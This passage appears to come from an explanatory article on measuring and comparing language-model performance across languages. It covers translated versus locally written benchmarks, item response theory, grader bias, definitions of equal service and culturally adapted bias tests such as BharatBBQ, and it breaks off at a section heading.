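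These results may underestimate what current chatbots can do. The experiment used only one search system, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored best on the benchmark, did not take part because the researchers could not connect it. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 39% of the questions correctly in the main test, more than twice its score in the search experiment. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way, so the gains from search are more informative than the scores.

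Search can also create a difference between languages when sources disagree. In their second experiment, Ki and colleagues changed a fact in the English article, such as a date, a name or a number, so that it contradicted the other article. All eight models tended to answer from the article in the language of the question. On average, the share of responses giving the original answer was 55.7 points higher when the question was in the language of the unaltered article. When the researchers altered the other article instead, the models again tended to answer from the article in the language of the question.

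Someone who asks in Korean and someone who asks in English can therefore get different answers from the same two pages, without learning that the pages disagree. Whether this harms the Korean speaker depends on which page is right. A preference for Korean sources may well help with a question about Korean law, but with a medical question it could lead the model to use an outdated Korean page instead of a correct English one.

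Ki and colleagues reduced the preference with further training. In three small open models, the gap fell from about 60 points to less than five on questions where the models had shown the preference. But this training requires knowing which version of each fact is correct, and a chatbot that finds two conflicting web pages usually doesn't have that information.

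## Can scores on different local tests be compared?

Scores on different local tests cannot be compared directly, because one test may be harder than the other. A translated test largely avoids this problem by using the same questions in every language, so it is better for comparing a skill such as arithmetic. But translation can change how hard a question is. In a study of just over 100 small models, nearly half of the mathematics problems tested and about a third of the general questions became harder or easier by more than the overall difference between the languages would explain. The measured gap between languages also depends on who translates the questions and who marks the answers.

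### What identical questions rule out

Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 70% in Tamil. If the questions are the same, the gap must come from the model, the translation, the marking or chance. If each language has its own test, the Tamil questions may also be harder. A difference in difficulty can even reverse the order of the two scores (Simpson's paradox).

For this reason, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, left out local exams when they measured gaps between languages and used only matched questions. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each possible answer. Developers use these models for jobs such as blocking harmful requests. Every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English, and the average loss ranged from 1.6 points in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil.

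Applications often accept a model's answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers also used the matched questions to test such thresholds. For each model, they chose the threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct, so the error rate doubled. With a separate Tamil test, they could not have told whether the extra errors came from the language or from harder questions.

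### How well a model predicts text

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) examines a more basic comparison between languages, which needs no questions at all. Language models write by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that has learned Finnish well should give a high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a Finnish text. Researchers convert each probability into a measure of surprise, where lower is better:

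surprise = −log₂(probability)

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. The usual measures average the surprise over tokens, characters or bytes. This invented example compares a sentence with its translation to show what can go wrong.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 3 | 6 |
| Probability of each token | 1/4 | 1/2 |
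| Surprise per token | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Surprise for the whole sentence | 6 bits | 6 bits |

The model gives each whole sentence a probability of 1/64, so it predicts the sentences equally well. Its per-token average is better in B only because the software split that sentence into more tokens. Sentence-level likelihood avoids this by adding up the surprise over the whole sentence.

The researchers compared six measures on 50 small models, each trained on only one of ten languages, using text with the same content. With five of the measures, the ranking of the languages closely followed the number of characters, bytes or tokens in the text (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, ignoring the sign). The sixth measure, the sentence total, had no significant correlation with any of these counts.

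The same problem appeared in BLOOM, an open multilingual model with well-documented training data. Its training data contained little Russian, yet Russian scored best of four languages on the measures averaged per token, because the tokenizer split Russian text into many small pieces. Only the measure totaled over each sentence ranked the languages by their share of the training data.

Sentence totals are comparable only if the texts mean the same thing. The comparison also needs about 500 sentences for a stable ranking, and it assumes that all languages convey roughly the same amount of information, which linguists dispute. It measures how well a model predicts text rather than how useful its answers are. A model could predict a Swahili sentence about land registration well and still give wrong advice about which form to file.

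### Local tests of unequal difficulty

*Apples to Apples?* is more cautious about tests with right and wrong answers. It accepts that a well-translated mathematics test may allow comparisons between languages. But it warns that equal scores on two local MMLU-style tests do not show comparable performance, because the tests' makers have not matched the difficulty of the questions.

Even a narrow task can differ between languages. MultiBLiMP tests whether models recognise correct agreement between subject and verb, as in "she walks" rather than "she walk". Chinese verbs have the same form with every subject, while Swahili verbs agree with about ten noun classes. The number of questions also varies, from seven in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian.

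MultiLoKo shows that scores on local questions are hard to interpret. Models generally did best in languages with plenty of digital text, but Tagalog, whose questions may have been simpler, had the second-highest average. Hupkes and Bogoychev tried to separate hard questions from poor language skills by also asking the models every local question in English. If models also do poorly on the English versions of the Bengali questions, weak Bengali is probably not the main reason for their low scores.

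The ranking of languages by score was similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.79. But Bengali rose from 26th place to 4th when its questions were in English, and Hindi rose from 14th to 5th. Their lower original rankings therefore seem to have come more from the models' weakness in these languages than from hard questions. Russian fell from 7th to 21st, possibly because the models were trained on the facts in Russian text and couldn't produce them in English. That possibility makes the English scores an unreliable measure of how difficult the questions are.

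A question about a Cambodian singer may be hard because the writer chose an obscure detail, or because the models were trained on little text about Cambodia. An obscure detail makes the comparison between languages unfair, but a lack of knowledge about Cambodia is a real weakness that a local test should reveal. Translating the question into English cannot show which of these made it hard.

Testing people on the same questions would help. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions about Kenya in Swahili and 80% on questions about the United States in English. If Kenyan and American adults each score 90% on the questions about their own country, the two sets are about equally hard for local adults. The model's 20-point gap would then be evidence that it knows less about Kenya than about the United States.

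### How filtering changes a local test

IndQA is a locally written benchmark about Indian culture and everyday life. It has 2,278 questions from 261 Indian experts in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) states that the benchmark is "not a language leaderboard" because the questions differ between languages. The company plans to use it to track improvement within a family of models.

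How OpenAI selected the questions is another reason not to compare scores between languages. It tested each question on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some also on GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it can also hide a real performance gap between languages.

Suppose the experts write 1,000 questions each in Hindi and Odia, and a single model fails 200 of the Hindi questions and 600 of the Odia ones. The developer keeps only the questions it failed. The model would score close to zero in both languages, although it originally failed three times as often in Odia. The Hindi test would contain only the hardest fifth of the original Hindi questions, while the Odia test would include many easier ones. A new model could score higher in Odia than in Hindi even if it handles Hindi better.

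Filtering also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that filtering may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, because the test consists of questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Filtering can also exaggerate progress. A new model that is no better than GPT-4o overall but makes different mistakes would probably score higher than GPT-4o, because the questions were chosen partly because GPT-4o got them wrong.

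### Separating ability from difficulty

Education researchers use item response theory to describe how a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured in logits. The test-taker can be a student or an AI model.

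| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The probability that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. If we add 1 to every model's ability in Tamil and 1 to the difficulty of every Tamil question, all the probabilities stay the same. The scores on a separate Tamil test could therefore equally come from strong models answering hard questions or weak models answering easy ones. Adding more models or more Tamil questions would not resolve this ambiguity. We need some questions that we can assume are equally difficult in both languages.

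A translated test relies on this assumption for all its questions. The assumption fails if a question shows differential item functioning, meaning it is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages explains. Suppose a model's ability is 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. On a question with a difficulty of 0.5, the model should have a 73% chance of success in English and 50% in Swahili. If its chance in Swahili is only 27%, the question is one logit harder in translation.

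This can happen even if the translation is correct. In a French multiple-choice question, for instance, the article before a blank may reveal the gender of the missing noun and rule out two of the options, a clue that the English original doesn't give.

### How many questions shift in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this theory to two translated benchmarks, MGSM and part of Global MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, then measured how similar the difficulty rankings were across languages. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every language), agreement was 0.544 for MGSM. For the Global MMLU questions, it was 0.647 in science and medicine and 0.564 in the other subjects.

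The MMLU result fits the idea that science changes less between languages than the humanities or business. Agreement was lowest for MGSM even though it contains only school mathematics, possibly because it includes Bengali, Telugu and Thai, while four of the seven MMLU languages in the study are European. Question difficulties were more similar between related languages, with a correlation of 0.67 for English and Spanish but only 0.19 for French and Telugu.

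The researchers then looked for the individual questions that had shifted:

1. They took the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors.
2. They used the anchors to put the difficulties in each language on the same scale as those in English.
3. For every other question, they measured the shift from English and tested whether it was larger than chance would explain.

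| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Share of tested questions that shifted, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift, all tested questions (logits) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest share on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. For a model with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question in English, the average shift changed that chance by about 22 percentage points.

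These shares exclude the anchors. If no anchors shifted, about 36% of all MGSM problems and 24% of all MMLU questions did.

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. Small models often handle Swahili badly, and on a multiple-choice test this alone can look like a change in the questions. Suppose models answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time in English and a hard one 30% of the time. If they mostly guess in Swahili, the figures might be 35% and 26%. The difference in difficulty then shrinks from 3.0 logits to 0.4. Because the one-parameter model does not account for guessing, the easy question seems to have become harder and the hard one easier, even if the translation is perfect. Guessing cannot explain the shifts in MGSM, where models have to produce a number.

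Shifts in individual questions matter less for choosing between models. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions by their difficulty in one language and compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking on the full test in another language. The median correlation was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU, even for models that weren't used to select the questions.

### The translator's effect on the gap

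Some of these shifts cancel out in a total score because some questions become harder and others easier. But if a translation makes every question, including the anchors, harder by the same amount, the shifts don't cancel out, and the change appears in the analysis as lower ability.

Researchers can detect such an effect by comparing two translations of the same questions. Du and colleagues did this for Belebele, the reading-comprehension test, and XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The 25 decision models answered the questions in English, in each benchmark's own human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

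| | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |

Scores were higher on the version translated by the language model in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, the gap between English and Tamil scores fell from 15.3 points to 6.2, so a developer could more than halve the reported gap by changing the translator.

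The smaller gap may not be the more accurate one. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay close to the English source when translating, which makes the text easier for other models to process. Tamil speakers don't phrase their requests like translated English, so the human version may be closer to actual use. But the comparison doesn't show how many mistakes either version contains. Older machine translation can have the opposite effect, as with Google Translate's version of MultiLoKo.

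### How PISA links languages

PISA is a survey of 15-year-olds' skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its 2025 round covers 91 countries and economies. Since students take the test in many languages, PISA faces the same problem as a translated AI benchmark. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* describes how the 2022 round dealt with this problem.

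National experts reviewed the questions for cultural problems and, on average, rated 81% of the mathematics questions as highly relevant to students' preparedness for life. Developers of AI benchmarks could ask speakers of each language for similar ratings.

PISA's statistical model resembles the one-parameter model but adds a second property of each question, discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. After the test, the analysts started by assuming that each question had the same properties in every group of students (one language in one country). These common questions served as anchors that put all the groups on one scale.

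If this assumption did not hold for a question in a particular group, the analysts estimated the question's properties separately for that group. The question still helped measure the students in that group but no longer helped link their scores to those of other countries. In rare cases, the analysts dropped the group's answers to the question.

In mathematics, more than 85% of the questions kept their common properties in 115 of the 125 groups. The method failed for reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 questions needed separate properties. The OECD concluded that it could not establish a strong link between Viet Nam's reading results and the international scale.

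Earlier research on students offers a rough comparison for the shifts in AI tests. Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur, in *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA*, compared reading tests from PISA 2000 and from PIRLS 2001, a survey of primary schools. In both, a pattern common to the national versions explained about 80% of the variation in question difficulty. The average shift was 0.33 logits in PISA and 0.39 in PIRLS, compared with the 1.14 and 1.50 that Dhar and colleagues found in AI models.

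Part of this difference comes from the methods. The school studies measured shifts from the international average, while the AI study measured them from English and left out the most stable questions. Estimates from about 100 models are also much less precise than estimates from thousands of students, and random error makes the average shift look larger.

Both kinds of test were less consistent in languages distant from English. For students, the problem was worse in non-Indo-European languages and in poorer countries. Translation cannot be the only reason, because the lowest agreement in PIRLS was in Belize, where pupils took the test in English. What they had learned at school, or how often they had to guess, may explain more than the wording.

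### Can anchor questions be trusted?

Kreiner and Christensen (2013), in *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness*, reanalysed the reading data from PISA 2006. They found very strong evidence of differential item functioning and concluded that the data did not support claims that the country rankings were robust. In 2022, PISA estimated separate properties for questions that did not fit, which addresses part of this criticism. For the 2025 round, the OECD says new evidence on comparability may still require adjustments.

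But the choice of anchors is partly circular. Analysts need questions whose difficulty has not shifted, and they identify them by comparing the questions with one another. Suppose translation makes eight out of ten questions one logit harder and leaves two unchanged. Analysts would probably treat the eight as unshifted, conclude that the test-takers are one logit less able than they are, and flag the two unchanged questions as unusually easy.

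Anchors also cannot make scores for local knowledge comparable, although they can help to compare mathematical skill in two languages. Suppose a developer adds the same 100 mathematics problems to a Swahili test about Kenya and an English test about the United States. A model scores 85% on the mathematics in both languages, but 60% on the questions about Kenya and 80% on those about the United States. An analysis with a single scale of ability would rate the model as equally able in both languages and the Kenyan questions as harder, even if the model scored lower on them because it had learned less about Kenya.

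### Graders that favour some languages

A gap in scores can also come from how answers are marked. Hupkes and Bogoychev used software to remove punctuation before checking models' answers against MultiLoKo's answer key. At first, the software missed Urdu punctuation, which affected the results of GPT-4o and Gemini.

Developers often use another AI model to grade longer answers. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested eight such graders on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four of the graders rated answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which give numerical scores that developers use to train chatbots.

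The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. Average scores for the most and least generously marked languages differed by about half a point on the five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models gave their lowest average score in English. Two further graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. The study did not cover the newest models.

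This bias can hide a real gap in answer quality between languages. If a chatbot's answers deserve an average of 4.0 in English and 3.7 in Hindi, a grader that adds half a point in Hindi would give them 4.0 and 4.2, so the chatbot would appear to serve Hindi speakers better when it actually serves them worse.

Researchers usually check an AI grader by giving it a good and a bad answer to the same question and recording how often it ranks the good one higher. This doesn't show whether the grader scores one language too high, because it can overrate both Ukrainian answers and still rank them correctly. In one example, a reward model ranked the better answer higher in both English and Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same pass mark to both languages, the worse answer failed in English and passed in Ukrainian. Across the reward models, the share of answers that passed differed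 between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

Uncertainty may be part of the cause. The researchers used the total surprise for each answer, the kind of measure that *Apples to Apples?* recommends, and found that reward models gave higher scores in languages they predicted less well. Uncertainty did not explain the whole effect, because scores still differed by language among answers with the same level of surprise.

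Multiple-choice tests avoid this bias because they need no judgement of quality, but IndQA relies on an AI grader, which checks each answer against the experts' criteria instead of giving an overall rating. That may reduce the bias, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this kind of marking.

Developers can correct for part of the bias by having the grader mark the same translated answers in every language, then subtracting its average generosity in each. In the study, this reduced the difference in pass rates by 61% on average. Translated answers are therefore useful even for a locally written test, because they show how much of a gap comes from the grader. The correction is only approximate, since the grader may be more generous on local topics that the translated answers do not cover.

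## What should "equal" mean when communities ask different things?

A developer that claims equal performance could mean any of four things:

- The model answers the same question equally well in every language.
- Every community gets the same share of correct answers overall.
- Every community's important topics meet a minimum standard.
- No other available model would do better for the worst-served language.

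A model can meet some of these standards and fail others. The minimum standard is the most useful for a claim of equal service, because it exposes poor answers where people need good ones and doesn't require every community to ask equally easy questions. A lower overall score alone doesn't prove unfairness. The community may ask harder questions, or developers may have put little work into the topics it cares about.

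*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that egalitarianism demands equality but does not specify what should be equal, and that the economist Amartya Sen started the debate over this in 1980.

### The same quality for the same question

The clearest definition of equal language skill is that a model answers the same question equally well in each language. Suppose a nurse asks about a drug dose and gets the right answer in English but the wrong one in Yoruba. The topic can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both languages. A translated benchmark can test for this kind of equality.

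However, a model can meet this standard even if it is equally bad in every language at what one community needs. In the earlier invented example, the model was only 50% accurate in both English and language L on the institutions of L's country, which were the subject of half the requests in L.

### The same usage-weighted score

A usage-weighted score measures how often users get correct answers. In the example, it was 88% in English and 69% in L, so English speakers got wrong answers to 12% of their requests and speakers of L to 31%. These errors affect the people who rely on the system, whatever the cause.

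But a developer could also make the scores equal by giving English speakers worse answers, which would help nobody. Measures of inequality have the same weakness. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, compare languages using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality:

Gini = average difference between two languages' scores ÷ (2 × average score)

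The average covers all pairs, including each language paired with itself. The result is 0 if all languages have the same score and approaches 1 if only one of many languages scores above 0. Scores of 80% and 60% give the same Gini as scores of 40% and 30%, so a low value doesn't show that the system works well for anyone.

Khanuja and colleagues applied the measure to English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, three models had average accuracies of 74.1%, 78.6% and 78.7%, but all three had a Gini coefficient of 0.88. The researchers conclude that average performance can rise without reducing inequality between languages.

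But most of that 0.88 reflects missing tests. Test questions existed in only three of the 23 languages, and the results imply that the other 20 counted as zero. Three equal scores and 20 zeros would already give a Gini of 0.87. The lack of tests is a serious gap, but better models could not have lowered this figure much.

### A minimum standard on important topics

A developer could instead promise at least 80% accuracy on every topic that matters to a community. The model in the example would fail this test in L because it is 50% accurate on local institutions, and better answers about science could not make up for that. Under this standard, two communities could both get adequate service even if their topics and average scores differed.

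The main difficulty is choosing the topics and the standard. How often people ask a question is a poor guide to its importance, since few people ask what to do after a snakebite but a wrong answer could kill them. The right standard also depends on the topic. A score of 80% may be enough for recipes but far too low for drug doses. A developer that makes these choices alone can set a standard that its model already meets.

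A minimum standard also ignores differences above the minimum. If the model is 81% accurate in L and 99% accurate in English, it passes in both, though speakers of L get wrong answers 19 times as often. Anyone claiming equal service therefore needs to report the size of the remaining gap as well as the pass.

### The best result for the worst-served language

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) considers how to choose between models when none is best in every language. It recommends choosing the model whose lowest score is highest, a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. This invented example shows how the rule differs from an average and from strict equality.

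| Model | English | L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 69% | 78.5% |
| B | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A has the highest average, and only C has equal scores. Rawls's rule selects B, which is better than C for both communities.

Choudhury and Deshpande applied the rule to published results on XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests. The model XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tests they examined, but the rule favoured another model, MMTE, on three of them.

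| Test | XLM-R: average | XLM-R: worst language | MMTE: average | MMTE: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

For tagging parts of speech, MMTE is an easy choice because it scores only 0.3 points lower on average and 27 points higher in the worst language. For recognizing names, it scores seven points lower on average, and its score in the worst language is still too low to be useful. Applied strictly, the rule allows any loss in other languages in exchange for the smallest gain in the worst one. One faulty test can also decide the result, so Choudhury and Deshpande advise first checking languages with unusually high or low scores.

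The rule has a practical advantage when nobody knows how much each language will be used. A model's average can't fall below its lowest score, whatever the mix of languages, so the model with the highest lowest score also has the highest guaranteed average.

An average needs a moral choice too, because someone must decide how much each language counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make that choice explicit with a single number, τ:

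weight of a language = (number of speakers)^τ ÷ sum of the same quantity over all languages

Suppose one language has 90 million speakers and another has 10 million. With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally and the weights are 90% and 10%. With τ = 0, every language counts equally and the weights are 50% each. With τ = 0.5, they are 75% and 25%.

Whether we count speakers or languages equally changes which languages developers should improve first. When Blasi and colleagues counted speakers equally, the priorities included Mandarin and Hindi. Counting languages equally moved the priority towards small ones such as North Sami. A compromise between the two favoured languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor language technology.

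### When a community asks harder questions

The hardest objection to comparing usage-weighted scores is that a low score may only reflect difficult questions. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on university mathematics and 95% accurate on simple facts, in both English and L. Mathematics makes up 30% of requests in English and 70% in L, and simple facts make up the rest. The usage-weighted scores are then:

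English: 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 95 = 84.5%

L: 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 95 = 70.5%

The gap is 14 points, although the model answers each type of question equally well in both languages. To close it without changing the English answers or those about simple facts, the developer would have to raise accuracy on mathematics in L to 80%, 20 points above English. Fairness does not seem to require that. A developer could also widen the gap just by attracting ambitious students in L.

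This objection rules out equal usage-weighted scores as a general requirement, but it does not justify every low score, because a topic can be hard for a model for different reasons. Mathematics is hard for most people too, but questions about how to register land in Ghana may be hard for a model only because its developer never collected the relevant documents.

### The Berkeley admissions data

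Accounting for difficulty can explain a gap without excusing it, as a case from 1973 shows. That autumn, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.2% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell found that the difference largely disappeared within individual departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

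The table covers the six largest departments, where about 44% of men and 30% of women got in.

| Department | Women's share of applicants (%) | Men admitted (%) | Women admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 62 | 82 |
| B | 4 | 63 | 68 |
| C | 65 | 37 | 34 |
| D | 47 | 33 | 35 |
| E | 67 | 28 | 24 |
| F | 48 | 6 | 7 |

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to these departments in the same proportions. The rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. The same calculation can be used to compare two language communities as if they had the same topic mix.

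Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated, but they did not think the whole system was fair. They wrote that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that people can still judge the outcome unfair because of what influenced the choice of department.

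*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) calls a variable "resolving" if an attribute such as a person's sex influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If we treat the choice of department as a resolving variable, it excuses the gap in admissions, but if we think women were pushed into that choice, it only shows how the gap arose. We cannot tell which view is right from admissions figures alone.

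Comparing within departments can also mislead. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there could hide discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out more generally that an unmeasured factor might affect both where people applied and whether they got in. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues allowed for such factors when they tested the figures for the six departments in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). They found no evidence of discrimination but could not rule it out, and they call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these data.

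For a language model, topics correspond to departments and correct answers correspond to admissions. Topic mix accounts for most of the 19-point gap between English and L, but to judge whether the gap is acceptable, we also need to know why the model is weak on the institutions of L's country and whether questions within each topic are equally hard in both languages.

The excuse is weaker for language models in one respect. Berkeley's departments had limited places and had to reject many applicants. A model can answer a question about Kenyan law correctly without getting one about American law wrong, although developers do have limited budgets.

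### Telling difficulty from neglect

Some evidence suggests that investment in a language depends more on money than on need. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted how many research papers covered that language better than its number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers had little academic incentive to add languages. These results concern published research and may not reflect how companies spend.

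*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model fair if every language reaches its "performance potential", the level realistically achievable with the resources now available. This is a reasonable target for developers, who can argue that they have to work with the text that exists, but it is too lenient as a definition of equal service. A language with few resources could have a very low potential, and a model that reached only that level would still count as fair.

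Good general performance is also possible in a language with relatively little web text. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared results in 30 languages with the amount of web text in each. Scores for models with downloadable weights correlated strongly (0.78) with the logarithm of the amount of text, but there was no significant relationship for two commercial models. However, this doesn't show that the models know local facts.

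Choudhury and Deshpande discuss whether unequal effort can justify unequal results. On one view, a gap is acceptable if it reflects the work people have put into each language, such as building datasets, but not if it comes from luck, such as Dutch resembling English. This may be a fair way to reward researchers, but it is a poor reason to give users worse service, since a farmer who speaks Yoruba has no control over how much data others collect.

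A more direct test would be whether local experts with ordinary sources can answer the questions easily. A developer could run it in four steps:

1. Sample real requests on each topic, with users' permission and without private details.
2. Ask people who know the subject locally, such as a nurse or a land-office clerk, to answer within 15 minutes using the laws, websites and reference books they normally use.
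3. Give the model the same questions, with web search if users have it.
4. Have other local experts mark both sets of answers without knowing which are the model's.

The developer could then divide the model's score by the experts' score. Blasi and colleagues use a similar ratio, performance divided by the best possible performance, to measure how useful a technology is in each language. Here are some invented results for L.

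| Topic | Model | Local experts | Model ÷ experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 88% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Next season's maize price | 35% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Registering inherited land | 50% | 95% | 0.53 |

The model and the experts both do badly on questions about maize prices, so those questions are probably just hard. Land registration is different because the experts find the answers easily.

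A low ratio shows that better answers are possible, but not who is responsible for the bad ones. The clerk may rely on paper records that no developer could have obtained. If the test were repeated for a well-served country and the model's ratio were 0.95 on American land registration, the topic would be an unlikely explanation for the 0.53. A high ratio can also hide neglect. Doctors and models may both struggle with a tropical disease because few researchers have studied it, though that neglect is not mainly the developer's.

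### Who gets lost in a community's topic mix

Anyone who calculates a usage-weighted score must decide what a community asks about, and that decision can become a stereotype. If football and national history are common in Turkish chats, a developer might improve the model on those topics and assume that Turkish speakers care little about chemistry, even though the topic mix doesn't show what any one person will ask next.

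A mix can also hide a minority in the same way that a translated benchmark hides a community. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of a language's users and sends 5% of the requests. Of its requests, 40% concern its own institutions, and nobody else asks about them. These questions are then 2% of all requests. If the model is 40% accurate on them and 90% accurate on everything else, the scores are:

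Whole community: 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 89%

Minority: 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 40 = 70%

Language technology can work better for some speakers of a language than for others. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Khanuja and colleagues note that Hindi alone has 58 dialects and that speakers also differ by caste, gender and religion, none of which their scores capture. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, tested models on matching fill-in-the-blank sentences completed by men and women, both native and non-native speakers. Performance differed between these groups, by amounts that varied across languages.

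Writing a separate test for every group is unrealistic. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, argue that there are too many cultures and languages for datasets to cover, and that each person belongs to several groups at once. Scores for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

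Developers can reduce the risk by publishing accuracy for each topic, so that people can weight the topics to match their own questions, and by calculating the overall score for several plausible mixes of topics, such as those that students, farmers and recent migrants ask about. They should also keep widely useful subjects in every language's test, even when few people ask about them, because poor answers may have discouraged people from asking.

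## Do translated tests of bias and safety have the same fault?

Yes, and the fault can be harder to notice. Translated tests of bias and safety cover the groups, stereotypes and rumours that mattered to the people who wrote the original. A model that doesn't know a local fact loses points on a knowledge test, but one that doesn't recognise a stereotype, or doesn't understand the question at all, can get a better score on a bias test. Translated tests are more useful for harms that are much the same everywhere.

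### A stereotype question in Hindi

BBQ, the English test for social bias, describes a situation involving two people and asks a question about them. In some versions the text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks one of the people may be relying on a stereotype. In other versions the text gives the answer, and these test whether the model can follow the text.

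A bias test might include the question, "A Black man and a white man were in a shop when some money disappeared. Who took it?" An American reader will recognise the stereotype. Even a perfect Hindi translation is still about Black and white Americans, while many stereotypes in India concern caste, region and religion. A local question might be which of two new town hall employees, a Dalit (from the bottom of the caste hierarchy) or a Brahmin (from the top), was hired to clean the toilets.

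*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts the whole of BBQ for India. It leaves out the questions about Black and white people and another 16 question templates, including one about the stereotype that Jews are greedy. It keeps 164 templates unchanged because the stereotypes also exist in India, and alters 20. For example, the original question about terrorism lists nationalities such as Iraqi, Libyan and Syrian, and the Indian version lists Afghan and Pakistani. *BharatBBQ* also adds 139 new templates, including 25 about caste and 41 about region. The new templates make up 43% of the final test, and a translation of BBQ would contain none of them.

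*Inspect India Evals* (2026), which uses BharatBBQ, argues that caste stereotypes are different in kind from American racial ones, so replacing "Black" with "Dalit" would not have been enough. One stereotype is that the Baniya, a trading caste, are business-minded. The question need not mention caste, because Indian readers can often infer it from surnames such as Agarwal and Goyal.

### Different reasons for a low bias score

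Here are invented results for 100 questions whose texts do not contain the answer. The bias score is the number of answers that fit the stereotype minus the number that go against it.

| | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | "Can't tell" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, questions about race | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Hindi translation, fair model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hindi translation, model guesses | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 |
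| Hindi translation, model lacks the stereotype in Hindi | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Hindi, questions about caste | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Someone who saw only the bias scores would conclude the model is fair in Hindi in all three translated cases. The questions that do contain the answer would expose the guessing model, because it would get only about a third of them right. They would not reveal the problem in the fourth row, where the model understands the text but does not associate these groups with theft in Hindi. Its score of zero is correct for American racial stereotypes, but the same model could have the caste bias in the last row.

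### What happened to scores in seven languages

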